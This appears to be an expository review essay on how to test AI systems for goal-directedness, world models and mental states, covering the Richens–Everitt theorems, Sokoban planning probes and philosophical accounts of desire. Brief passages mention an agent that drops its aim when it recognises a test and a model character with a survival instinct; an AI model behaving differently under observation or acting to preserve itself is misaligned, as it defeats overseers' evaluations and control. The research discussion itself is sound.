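Richens and Everitt prove that if a system decides almost as well as possible after each of a large enough set of changes to its environment, its policy contains an approximate causal model of that environment. A causal model specifies which things affect which others, and how strongly, so one can use it to predict what will happen if somebody changes one of them. Richens and Everitt measure performance by regret, the average utility a system loses compared with the best possible policy.

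The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The decision doesn't affect the conditions that make it good or bad, much as a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather.
- The best decision depends on those conditions.
- The system learns what has changed but can't practise afterwards.
- It copes with every change that resets or shifts the value of any variable without reference to the others, including variables it can't observe, and with every mixture of such changes.
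- The tester knows the system's utility function.

A few finely balanced environments are exceptions, because a variable in them happens to make no difference to expected utility.

An invented example shows how the proof works. An AI sends each new patient to an isolation ward or a general ward without knowing anything about that patient. It scores 1 for isolating an infected patient or sending an uninfected one to the general ward, and 0 otherwise. It should therefore choose isolation whenever more than half of the patients are infected.

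The tester first tells the AI that nobody has been vaccinated, and it chooses isolation. The tester then adds patients who are certainly uninfected until the AI switches to the general ward. Suppose it switches when unvaccinated patients make up 71.4 per cent of the total. If the AI chooses perfectly, half of all patients are infected at that point, so the infection rate among the unvaccinated is 0.5/0.714, or 70 per cent.

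Next, the tester says that everyone has been vaccinated, and the AI chooses the general ward. The tester then mixes in patients who are certainly infected, and the AI switches to isolation when vaccinated patients make up 62.5 per cent of the total. The other 37.5 per cent are all infected, so infected vaccinated patients must make up 12.5 per cent of the total to bring the overall infection rate to 50 per cent. The infection rate among the vaccinated is therefore 0.125/0.625, or 20 per cent.

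We can thus infer from the AI's choices that vaccination lowers the risk of infection from 70 to 20 per cent. The AI could not have chosen well from hospital records alone. Vaccinated patients might have fewer infections in the records only because they are richer and live in less crowded homes, in which case vaccinating everyone would change little. The full proof repeats the procedure, working back from the variables that directly affect the score to their causes, and then to the causes of those causes.

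A tester can recover only a less exact model from an imperfect AI. If the hospital AI can lose up to 0.05 points per patient, it might switch when unvaccinated patients make up anywhere between 67.9 and 75 per cent of the total. The tester can then say only that the infection rate among unvaccinated patients is between 67 and 74 per cent. With a permitted loss of 0.4 points, the AI could send everyone in these mixtures to the general ward, and the tester would learn almost nothing about the rate from its choices. Richens and Everitt prove that the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to regret when regret is small, and that the model may miss weak causal relations.

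The theorem complements the result of Bellot and colleagues, in which two medical AIs with the same goal and the same record would treat new patients differently. Their behaviour under one set of conditions was consistent with two world models. The theorem shows that near-perfect behaviour under enough sets of conditions determines the world model, apart from small errors.

### Competence at many goals

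Richens and colleagues vary the goal instead of the conditions. Their agent receives each goal as an instruction, which may be a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The environment has a finite number of states and rules that never change. The agent can observe the environment fully and get from any state to any other, and its policy involves no chance.

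The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal of up to n steps, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible, so δ is the permitted rate of failure relative to a perfect agent. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices then determine the probability P that a given action leads from one given state to another, with an error of at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

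They call the full set of these probabilities a world model because it is enough to simulate the environment. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that other researchers have applied the term to video generators and learned simulators, among other things, and that its meaning is still ambiguous. The grid maps decoded in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* would not be world models in the first sense, because they show where things are but not what the agent's moves will do.

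The proof relies on choices that resemble bets. Suppose a robot has to push a sticking door ten times, and each push opens it with probability 0.7. Before it starts, the robot chooses whether its goal is for the door to open at most r times or more than r times.

| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Better goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than 6 |
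| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most 8 |

A robot that always picks the better goal switches when r reaches 7, and the tester infers a probability of 0.7. With 1,000 pushes it would switch at 700, which gives a much finer estimate. A robot that only has to achieve half the best possible success rate could pick either goal when r is 6 or 7. It might switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the tester's estimate could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8.

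Testing an agent on longer goals can make up for its unreliability. For a probability of 0.7 and an agent with half the best possible success rate, the formula limits the error to 0.31 at a depth of 10 and to 0.03 at a depth of 1,000. An agent that usually fails at very long goals must therefore still have an accurate model if it does reasonably well compared with a perfect agent.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an action causes an accident once in a hundred times, the permitted error for a perfect agent at a depth of 100 is 0.014, which is larger than the accident's probability of 0.01. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that the agent's policy treats the accident as impossible. This is a serious gap for safety, because testers often most want an agent to have taken rare accidents into account.

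The theorem also doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not contain a world model. For example, a robot that has to open a door with its next action must rank pushing as more likely to work than pulling, but it doesn't need to encode that pushing works 70 per cent of the time.

Adapting to new conditions requires more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose two lamps in a room always light up together because one triggers the other. A robot can achieve any goal involving the lamps without knowing which one is the trigger, but if somebody may cut the wire to one of them, it needs to know. A tester who changes only the instructions may therefore overestimate how well an agent would cope with a changed environment.

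### Systems that are only partly competent

Real systems meet neither theorem's conditions exactly. Most are good at some goals and very bad at others, and one complete failure makes an error guarantee that covers all goals useless. To test whether their method still works in such cases, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the method recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to pursue longer goals.

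This is encouraging, but a language-model agent that edits software faces far more than 20 states and sees only some of them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to some cases of this kind and proves that less general agents also contain enough information to compute a model. Richens and Everitt expect systems that are robust to fewer changes to contain less causal knowledge, but still some. They have not proved this.

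A tester can't check an agent's competence at every goal, but the proof by Richens and colleagues needs only a small family of either-or goals, like the robot's bets, which the tester can present directly. Success would show that the agent has the information, but not that it uses the information in its ordinary work. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove the existence of a world model, not its use for planning. Failure is also inconclusive, because an agent may have a good model and plan badly with it.

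### Why a world model is not a goal

Richens and Everitt prove that someone with an accurate causal model can work out good policies for any utility function over the same variables. Similarly, a city map is equally useful for delivering mail and for planning a burglary. Finding a world model in a system therefore shows part of what the system could do, but doesn't reveal its goals.

The theorems also assume that the goal is known. In the hospital, the tester had to know how the AI's choices were scored before inferring anything from the point at which it switched. Richens and colleagues describe a relation between a goal, an environment and a policy in which any two can be used to find the third. Planning derives the policy from the goal and a model of the environment. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the policy and the model, although the ambiguities that Amin and Singh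 describe limit what it can recover. The method that Richens and colleagues propose infers the model from the policy and the goal.

A tester who has only a system's behaviour does not know its beliefs or its goals. Richens and colleagues show that their method can recover an agent's picture of the world, even a false one, if the agent acts consistently with that picture. But the method does not tell the tester whether a mouse that keeps going to the right after the cheese has moved wants the cheese. To discover that the mouse is mistaken about where the cheese is, the tester would first have to assume that it wants the cheese.

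### The machine with a stored table

Richens and colleagues prove their theorem for any competent agent, however it works, so it also applies to an agent that only looks up answers. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined such a machine for typed conversation. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Its replies are as sensible as a person's, but Block held that the machine has no intelligence of its own and that any intelligence in its replies belongs to its programmers.

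An equivalent robot would have a table listing the right move for every goal and every sequence of events. It would pass any test of persistence or plasticity within the range of its table. A tester could also extract a world model from its choices, because whoever filled in the table had to know how the world works. The theorems show that flexible success requires certain information, but they don't restrict how a system stores or processes it, so they don't refute Block.

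The usual reply to Block is that the table would be too large. For the charging robot's five-by-five grid, a table with a move for every layout of the walls and every position of the robot and its charger would need about 660 trillion entries, which engineers could just about store. But a ten-by-ten grid has 180 possible walls and about 10⁵⁴ layouts, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. A robot that can handle any layout of that grid must compute its moves in some way that takes less storage. This doesn't refute Block's point about what is possible in principle, but it matters to someone testing a real machine.

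Actual tests, however, are finite. A table can pass a test of 300 known mazes by covering only those 300, and it would fit on a memory card. The size argument works only if the builder can't foresee the conditions, so the tester should draw them at random after the system is finished. A table that covers half of the possible conditions and fails in the rest would pass 20 such tests about once in a million attempts. A run of successes is therefore strong evidence against a table, but only for the kind of condition that the tester draws from, so success in mazes with fixed walls reveals little about a grid with moving walls.

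Even if a test rules out a lookup table, the system may be using heuristics rather than planning. Heuristics are rules of thumb, such as "follow the left-hand wall", which is compact and works in many mazes. Nobody has proved how much flexible behaviour a large collection of heuristics can produce.

### Does the mechanism matter if the behaviour is the same?

Adam Shimi and Richard Ngo, who both write about AI safety, disagreed about this in an online exchange. Shimi wanted to call any two systems with the same behaviour equally goal-directed. He argued that knowing how a system works may be an efficient way to predict its behaviour, but that the definition of goal-directedness shouldn't depend on how the system works.

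Ngo doubted that anyone could build two generally intelligent systems that behaved identically but thought differently, except by using something like an infinite table. He considered such cases too remote to guide everyday concepts. He pointed out that a rocket builder needs a notion of length but can ignore how strangely it behaves near the speed of light.

He also gave the realistic example of AlphaGo, which searches through many possible games before it moves, but has a network that plays very well on its own. It would be hard to tell the network from the complete program by their moves, but knowing which one searches helps predict what they will do in positions nobody has seen them play.

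Shimi later said that his case was less settled than he had assumed, though he still thought researchers could learn a lot about goal-directedness from behaviour alone. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* gives the example of a program that might solve mazes by good heuristics or by systematic search, which it treats as different mechanisms behind the same behaviour. Shimi's view is closer to the paper's than it first appears. He replied in a comment that the two programs wouldn't behave identically in every maze, but that they might match in all the mazes used for training and testing, which he saw as the real difficulty.

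He and Ngo agree on that point, which is the one that matters for testing. If two systems behaved identically in every possible situation, a developer who cared only about behaviour could ignore differences in their mechanisms, but nobody ever has evidence about every situation. Systems that have behaved identically so far may still behave differently in new situations, and their mechanisms are among the best clues to which situations those will be.

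*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* suggests calling a system mechanistically goal-directed if it can be separated into a goal and a process that pursues the goal. It conjectures that systems which behave in a goal-directed way will also have this structure, at least if their goals are complicated and their environments diverse. The theorems about world models don't settle this conjecture, so researchers have to examine the internals of particular systems.

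### Plans inside a puzzle-playing network

The clearest case so far comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to finish. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game from rewards alone. The network is "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it no component for predicting the effects of its moves. It plays on an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes and four targets.

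A network of this type is far too small to contain Block's table. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes a network with 1.29 million parameters. The boxes, targets and player can be arranged in about 24 trillion ways, even ignoring differences in wall layout. But the network could still have been relying on heuristics.

Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They used probes to look for plans in the network's activity at each square of the grid. One probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, and another the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Both did much better than probes given only the puzzle. Together, the predictions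 for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

The routes also changed as one would expect of plans. In some puzzles, the network began with an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps at the start, the decoded plans became more accurate. During training, these plans appeared at about the same time as the network became able to benefit from extra time.

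Bush and colleagues tested whether the network used the plans by editing them. They built 200 puzzles in which the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The network normally took the short route. They added the activity pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for a suitable direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar strength. They edited each of the network's three layers separately.

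| Layer edited | Player's route: plan edit | Player's route: random edit | Box's route: plan edit | Box's route: random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits succeeded surprisingly often, and their success varied greatly between patterns, so disturbing the network is sometimes enough to make it take the longer route. But the plan edits did much better in nearly every comparison, and the network still finished the puzzle. This is good evidence that the decoded plans guided its moves.

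### Which information does the network use?

Taufeeque and colleagues tried similar edits in difficult puzzles, changing the activity at a single square and counting how often the network's next relevant action changed to match. The best-case column counts a case as a success if the network could be steered in at least one alternative direction that didn't obviously ruin the puzzle. The accuracy score combines how many cases a probe finds with how many of its findings are correct.

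| What the probe reads | Accuracy score (out of 100) | Average effect of edits | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to be moved | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to be filled | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

A probe can evidently detect information that has little influence on behaviour. The probe for the next box was slightly more accurate than the one for the player's direction, yet edits based on either probe rarely worked. The planned movements of the boxes seem to determine what the network does, and the player's steps mostly follow from them. The player's direction had a much larger effect in the experiments by Bush and colleagues, probably because they used simple puzzles with two clear routes and edited many squares at once.

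Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of evidence can be circular, since a network that responds sensibly to edits of its internal state already behaves as if it had a causal model. The warning applies to anyone who assumes the network will respond sensibly. Taufeeque and colleagues measured whether it did, and found very little sensible response for three of their four probes.

When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped editing a plan, the network usually worked out a better one and followed it. They offer a less interesting explanation for this apparent persistence inside the system. They had edited only one square at a time, so activity at the other squares still reflected the old plan and may have overridden the change.

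The two groups disagree about how the network arrives at its plans. Bush and colleagues think it searches forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and evaluates routes as it goes. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) tentatively concluded that the network doesn't compare several plans and choose the best, because they could find no record of how good each plan was. Later work brings the two accounts closer. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the connections that extend a plan from one square to the next. Some extend it forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. At an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along the route and erases its last few steps, so another route can take its place.

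These connections encode how each move changes a position, so they are part of a learned world model. The theorem of Richens and colleagues does not establish whether an agent uses its world model, but researchers have found that this network uses part of its model.

### From plans to goals

In the Sokoban experiments, successful edits changed the network's route, but it still put the boxes on the targets. The edits therefore show that the network has plans and acts on them, but not that it has a separate representation of its goal. Of the four probes, the one closest to a goal, which tracked the next target to be filled, had the weakest effect. The network's preference for targets may be built into the connections that extend plans backwards from them, rather than represented by a single pattern of activity that stands for "boxes belong on targets".

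*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* argues that researchers should use interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal. In Sokoban, researchers could test this directly by editing the network's activity so that it treats an ordinary square as a target. If the edit changed a stored goal, the network should revise its whole plan around the new square and still head for it when a wall blocks the first route or the boxes start elsewhere. If only the next move changed, the edit probably affected a step in the plan. To test whether the goal is stable, researchers could slightly weaken the activity that stores it and see whether the network restores that activity.

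Even a successful edit would leave some questions open, including whether the stored state counts as a desire. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the problem of how finely to describe a goal also affects tests of mechanisms. A pattern that makes the network push boxes to a square might stand for that square, for any square of that colour, or for whatever earned a reward in training. To separate these possibilities, the researcher has to repeat the edit in puzzles where each possibility would lead to different moves.

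## Can a system be flexible and integrated without having mental states?

Even if researchers found a stored goal in a network, they would still have to decide whether it was a desire. Philosophers have approached this question through hard cases, such as objects that behave flexibly without a mind and people who plainly want something but show no flexible behaviour.

### The ball in the bowl

A ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after someone pushes it, and it gets there from any point on the side. It therefore seems to have both persistence and plasticity. Its scores on Lee and McShea's measures depend on friction. In a smooth bowl, the ball rolls from side to side and spends almost as much time moving away from the bottom as towards it, so P is close to 0. In a bowl of thick syrup, it sinks to the lowest point without overshooting, so P is 1, and Q is also 1 if the tester measures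 distance along the surface.

Nagel excluded the ball in the bowl by requiring integration, which a thermostat has. When a house cools, the thermostat's thermometer responds, the switch closes and the heater starts. When someone pushes the ball, gravity and the slope bring it back, but no part of the ball or the bowl adjusts to correct for the push. Nagel also required that the parts be able to vary independently. A thermostat's switch can jam while its thermometer still works, but the force that pulls the ball back depends entirely on where the ball is.

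Parts can also affect each other without being integrated in this sense. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama imagine a ball that dents an elastic sheet, and a dent that then steers the ball. They use this image to explain how actions change the conditions for later actions, and they warn against treating the ball as the agent. A ball and a soft mattress affect each other in the same way, but the ball settles into its dent wherever it happens to be. Parts are integrated only if their changes correct departures from a particular outcome.

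A tester can check for integration by disconnecting parts. A thermostat, unlike the ball, has a wire connecting its thermometer to its switch. If the tester cuts that wire, both parts may still work, but the house no longer stays at the set temperature.

The requirement excludes the ball but admits the thermostat and the homing torpedo. Nagel meant his theory to cover self-regulating machines, so this isn't a flaw in it. But few people would credit either device with beliefs or desires, so integration and flexibility together are poor evidence of a mind. More integration doesn't obviously make the evidence stronger. The brain, hormones and kidneys together regulate water in the blood, even during sleep, yet hardly anyone thinks this system wants anything.

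### Goals without the usual behaviour

People can also have goals that these criteria miss. In 1959, the philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out that people search for things that don't exist, such as the Holy Grail. Some accounts define goal pursuit by feedback from the goal, as when a torpedo steers by sounds from a ship. Because a nonexistent cup can't provide feedback, these accounts wrongly imply that a knight searching for the Grail isn't pursuing it.

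The main behavioural scores fail here too. P and Q require a distance to the goal, and the Grail has no location. MEG would be 0, because all routes are equally useless for finding it. A tester could substitute an achievable goal, such as visiting every chapel named in the legends, and this might predict the knight's route very well. But a pilgrim with the same list of chapels would take the same route. To tell them apart, the tester could change what the knight believes by planting a convincing replica of the Grail in one of the chapels. The knight would stop searching, while the pilgrim would continue to the next chapel.

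Douglas Ehring raised a related objection to Nagel in 1984. Nagel required that a system be able to adjust its parts to achieve its goal, but no adjustment can achieve an impossible goal. For example, an amateur mathematician may spend years trying to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, which Ferdinand von Lindemann proved impossible in 1882. She tries one method after another and corrects her drawing whenever her hand slips, so her behaviour is flexible in the everyday sense. But Nagel's definition implies that she doesn't have the goal that explains her work.

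Barandiaran and Rama allow for goals that are out of reach. A migratory bird may fly towards a breeding ground that climate change has made uninhabitable, and a musician may keep training to perform in a concert hall that has been demolished. In both cases the goal still shapes behaviour, and it is easy to see how, because the goal was once achievable. The mathematician's goal was never achievable, so her case depends more on what she believes.

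A person with a paralysed arm may want to lift it but be unable to move it at all. The number of moves is 0, so P is undefined, and MEG is 0 because none of her choices affects the arm. The score proposed by Everitt and colleagues handles her case better. Even using her full ability, she would do no better than chance, so their formula divides zero by zero. This is the right result because the task can't measure her goal-directedness.

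She can still ask someone to lift the arm for her, so a tester who talks to her will have good evidence of what she wants. Some people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, can communicate only by moving their eyes. An observer who doesn't notice those movements might record no goal-directed behaviour, even though the person has many desires.

### Defining a goal by what would happen

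One could try to save the behavioural approach by saying that a system has a goal if it would pursue that goal in suitable conditions. On this view, the cat at the empty mousehole is trying to catch a mouse because it would chase one if one appeared. Tugby argues that this definition faces the same difficulties as attempts to define dispositions, such as fragility, by what an object would do if something happened to it.

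The philosopher C. B. Martin described a live wire attached to a machine that cuts the power the instant a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live now, but no current would flow if someone touched it to test it. In a similar case from Tugby, the cat's owner would produce some salmon as soon as a mouse appeared, and the cat would lose interest in the mouse. The cat is waiting for a mouse now, but the mouse's appearance, which was supposed to reveal this goal, would remove it. Lowell Nissen had raised such cases in 1981, more than a decade before Martin. In one, a person wants to unlock a door but would give up on seeing an intimidating lock. In another, a person wants to lift a heavy weight but would immediately pull a muscle when they tried.

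David Lewis proposed adding a condition that the object's relevant internal properties stay the same during the test. For the cat, the test is then what it would do if a mouse appeared and the cat's psychology didn't change for a while. This condition deals with the salmon, but not with obstacles that leave the system unchanged. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods can prevent the reaction by absorbing the radiation, without altering the uranium's internal properties. Similarly, a bird of prey may try to kill its victims but only wound them because their shadows disorient it.

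The definition can also count behavior as directed at a goal when it isn't. Lewis imagined a polystyrene dish that isn't fragile but makes a noise when struck. A listener who hates the noise would tear the dish apart, so the dish would break if struck. Similarly, the cat would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, but that doesn't show that it is crouching at the mousehole to get cream.

Saying that the system would reach its goal if nothing got in the way does not fix the definition, because nobody can list everything that might get in the way. If an obstacle is anything that prevents success, the definition means only that the system would succeed unless something made it fail. Even a stone would meet this condition for the goal of reaching London, since its lack of legs would count as an obstacle.

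David Manley and Ryan Wasserman offer a more promising proposal, that something has a disposition if it would respond in the right way in a suitable proportion of cases. Tests of goal-directedness already resemble this, since they count successes across many conditions. On this view, the cat can be hunting mice even if salmon would sometimes distract it. But someone still has to decide which cases to include and what proportion is enough, and Tugby notes that this proposal, too, has been called trivial.

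Tugby suggests reversing the order of explanation. Goal-directedness may be a real property, or power, that explains how a system would behave, just as a wire's being live explains what would happen if someone touched it. A power can exist without ever having its effect, so this view can account for goals that are never achieved. Tugby admits it is less clear that anything can have a power to do the impossible, so the mathematician's goal remains difficult to explain. The view also needs a way to distinguish the cat's power from salt's power to dissolve, such as comparing how persistent and plastic they are.

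For testing, it matters less that the definition fails, because what a system would do can be good evidence of its goal without being what the goal consists in. The counterexamples do show what to check, and each has a counterpart in AI:

- An agent that drops its aim when it recognises a test is like the wire whose power goes off when touched.
- Security software that blocks an agent's commands is like the boron rods, because the model itself hasn't changed.
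- A harness that retries failed commands is like the angry listener, because it produces the expected result even if the model has no tendency to do so.

A tester can deal with the last two by removing the extra software and repeating the test in a sealed environment. The first is harder to deal with because the test itself causes the change.

### What more might a mental state require?

Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, distinguishes two ways of deciding whether an artificial system is an agent. Researchers taking a behavioural approach check whether the system looks as if it is acting, much as a field biologist would watch an unfamiliar species. Those taking an architectural approach start from clear examples of agents, usually people, and try to identify which internal structures enable them to act. Most of the disagreement about mental states in AI comes from this difference.

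Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024, *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*). This view descends from Dennett's proposal and Donald Davidson's work. It doesn't require a system to be conscious to have beliefs and desires, and it allows very simple creatures to have beliefs. The philosopher David Chalmers says that language models plausibly have beliefs and desires if interpretationism is correct (quoted in Congdon, 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*).

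*What Does ChatGPT Want?* (Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, 2025) develops a version of this view. According to *Mask or Mind?* (Berger and Dung, 2026), Goldstein and Lederman favour the theory of a model's beliefs and desires that best combines accuracy, precision and tractability. For example, if a model books train tickets, "It wants something" is accurate but too imprecise to predict anything. A list of the model's replies to every possible message could be accurate and precise, but nobody could use it. "It wants to find the user the cheapest train to Leeds" is easy to use, and it predicts that the model will compare fares and search again if the first website is down.

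By these standards, interpretationists have little reason to attribute a desire to the thermostat, since a simple rule describes it just as well. Block's machine is harder for them, because its stored replies would be as easy to interpret as a person's. They can accept that the machine has beliefs, or they can add a condition about how a system produces its behaviour. Adding that condition means giving up the claim that predictive success is enough for having mental states.

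Realists hold that beliefs and desires are internal states with particular causal roles. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists four conditions for an internal state to count as a belief: it should generally be accurate where one would expect the system to get things right, be consistent with the system's other such states, occur across different subjects or tasks, and guide what the system does. The metal strip that bends with temperature in an old thermostat is usually accurate and controls the heater. But it serves only one task and has no other states to be consistent with, so it falls well short of a belief.

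Realists can easily explain the search for the Grail, because a person can represent something that doesn't exist. They can also say what the paralysed person's desire consists in without mentioning any movement. But as Tugby points out, it is hard to see how simple goal-directed systems could literally contain representations. If having a goal always required a representation, torpedoes might not be goal-directed at all. It seems better to require representations for desires but not for goal-directedness in general.

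Realists also disagree about language models. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that models meet key conditions of several theories of representation. They separately examine whether models have dispositions to act, since a system could represent a great deal without wanting anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words would have literal meaning only if the model had certain kinds of intention, which it can't plausibly have. If they are right, a model's statement that it wants to help has no literal meaning, so it doesn't report a desire.

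Agency may not require a mind. Tyler Burge argued in 2009 that some very simple organisms act without perceiving or thinking. A single-celled paramecium swims by coordinating its many tiny hairs, and the whole organism does this, unlike a reaction in one of its parts. Wong notes that this idea weakens a common argument that AI systems can't act because they don't understand anything. It also means that demonstrating agency in an AI system would not by itself show that the system had desires.

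### Goals that matter to the system

Barandiaran and Rama think that neither flexible behaviour nor representations explain why success should matter to the system. They ground goals in self-maintenance. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself, and its parts depend on one another to do so. A heart that stops pumping has failed by the body's own standard, because the other organs need the blood it pumps and the heart needs those organs. Barandiaran and Rama extend this idea to behaviour. A person's habits also support one another, and together they form an identity that the person's actions help to maintain.

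They don't simply identify a goal with the state in which a system tends to end up. If it were, no system could ever fail, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. Instead, they look at a whole course of action:

- The goal has to shape the action from early on. A person who happens to find a 50-euro note on a walk wasn't walking in order to find it.
- The system has to be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to another method.
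- Success and failure both have to make a suitable difference to what the system does next. A faulty washing machine that repeats its programme for ever doesn't meet this condition.

Barandiaran and Rama apply these requirements to a well-known mistake by infants between 8 and 12 months old. An infant repeatedly finds a toy in box A, then watches an adult put it in box B. A few seconds later, the infant reaches for A again. Barandiaran and Rama conclude that the infant wants the toy but that a recently formed habit interferes with getting it. They point out that infants change direction if someone moves box A while they are crawling towards it, look towards other people more after failing to find the toy, and make the mistake less often when standing up. A tester who looked only at the final reach might conclude instead that the infant was after box A, or had no goal beyond repeating a movement.

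They accept that a machine can be goal-directed, but they think its designer or user supplies the goal. A robot that stops after finishing a task may only have reached the end of its instructions, and failing would have made no difference to it. The same seems true of a language-model agent that fails to book a train. An agent that earned money to pay for its own computing power would come closer to maintaining itself, although engineers would still keep its parts working.

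This is a plausible account of why organisms have something at stake and most machines don't. It is less useful for predicting behaviour, since an agent may pursue a borrowed goal as stubbornly as one of its own. Barandiaran and Rama also separate having goals from intentional control, which they regard as the further ability to choose and reorganise one's own goals. An infant can pursue the toy without that ability.

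In earlier work, Leonard Dung treats agency as several dimensions instead of a single property that a system has or lacks. The dimensions are how goal-directed and autonomous a system is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it can plan, and whether it can act for reasons. For example, a thermostat affects its surroundings directly but doesn't plan, while a chess program plans many moves ahead but affects only the game. This approach avoids a pointless argument about whether a thermostat is "really" an agent. But people who disagree about mental states will still disagree about the last dimension, whether a system such as a language model acts for reasons.

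### Which part of an AI system has the goal?

A harness can greatly change a model's test scores, so it isn't obvious whether any mental states belong to the model alone or to the model and harness together. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini discuss simulated characters that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built from a language model and a written memory. They suggest that such an agent believes something when its memory contains a sentence that states it. One agent's initial description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Without that goal, the many conversations it then held during the day would have had little in common.

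The model supplied the ability to plan, but the goal concerning that party came from text stored outside the model, so the assembly is the better candidate for having the goal. A tester could check this by swapping parts. If the goal moves to another agent along with the text, the text is carrying it. If the goal remains when the text is changed but disappears when the model is replaced, it belongs more to the model.

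Menon and colleagues ran something close to half of this test when they had other models take over from GPT-4o mini. Only some of those models recovered from the drift they inherited, so both the record and the model influenced which goal the agent pursued.

Even the bare model may be too large a unit to attribute some desires to. The same model can bargain for a buyer in one conversation while bargaining for a seller in another. If the model had both desires, it would want the price to be both low and high. Attributing one desire to each conversation avoids the contradiction. A preference that appears in every conversation, such as a reluctance to help with fraud, is better attributed to the model.

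The unit might also be a character that the model produces. Developers first train a language model to predict many kinds of text. According to Anthropic's persona selection model, published in 2026, the model learns to simulate many characters this way, and later training favours one of them, the helpful assistant. The assistant could then have goals that the underlying model doesn't share, just as an actor playing Hamlet need not want revenge.

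Berger and Dung describe evidence that some of a model's internal states depend on the character it is playing. Oscar Gilg (2026) trained a probe that seems to track how much a model likes a task. When the model was acting as the assistant, the signal was strong for mathematics and weak for writing fraudulent emails. When it took on an "evil" character, the signal became strong for the fraudulent emails. If the probe tracks a desire, the desire seems to belong to the character. A state that stayed the same across characters would be better evidence that the model itself has a desire.

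A goal that exists only while a model plays a role may disappear when the role changes. Christina Lu and colleagues (2026) found that the assistant character was stable during coding and writing tasks but tended to weaken in philosophical or emotional conversations. Chalmers suggests that if a model never dropped a character, interpretationists would have no reason to say it was only playing a part. Berger and Dung add that realists could still look for a difference in the mechanism. An agent that plays a character with a survival instinct, even temporarily, may do as much harm as one that truly wants to survive.

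### A company and its directors

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that organised groups, including companies, can be agents. One of their main reasons is that a group's conclusions can't always follow the majority of its members. Suppose three directors agree that their company should expand only if demand will be high and the factory can be ready in time.

| Director | Demand will be high | Factory can be ready | Company should expand |
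|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each condition for expansion and a majority also rejects expansion. To act consistently, the company has to overrule the majority on at least one question. If the directors vote only on the conditions, the company will expand even though two of the three oppose expansion. Its decision then depends on how it combines the directors' views.

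Like a company, an AI assembly may have a goal that none of its parts has alone. The comparison isn't exact, because a company's members have minds. A director can understand the company's goal, disagree with it and resign, while a memory file can't do any of these things. In most harnesses, the model does nearly all the interpreting. Some assemblies contain several models that check and overrule one another, which makes them more like a board.

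The table compares six systems. "Disputed" means that the answer depends on which philosophical account is right. The entries for the paralysed person concern only the goal of lifting her arm.

| System | Persistence | Plasticity | Integration | Mental states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Thermostat with heating and cooling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not (disputed) |
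| Bacterium swimming towards food | Weak | Yes | Yes | Probably not (disputed) |
| Person who wants to lift a paralysed arm | Not visible | Not visible | Broken between brain and arm | Yes |
| Language-model agent | Varies with the task | Varies with the task | Disputed | Disputed |
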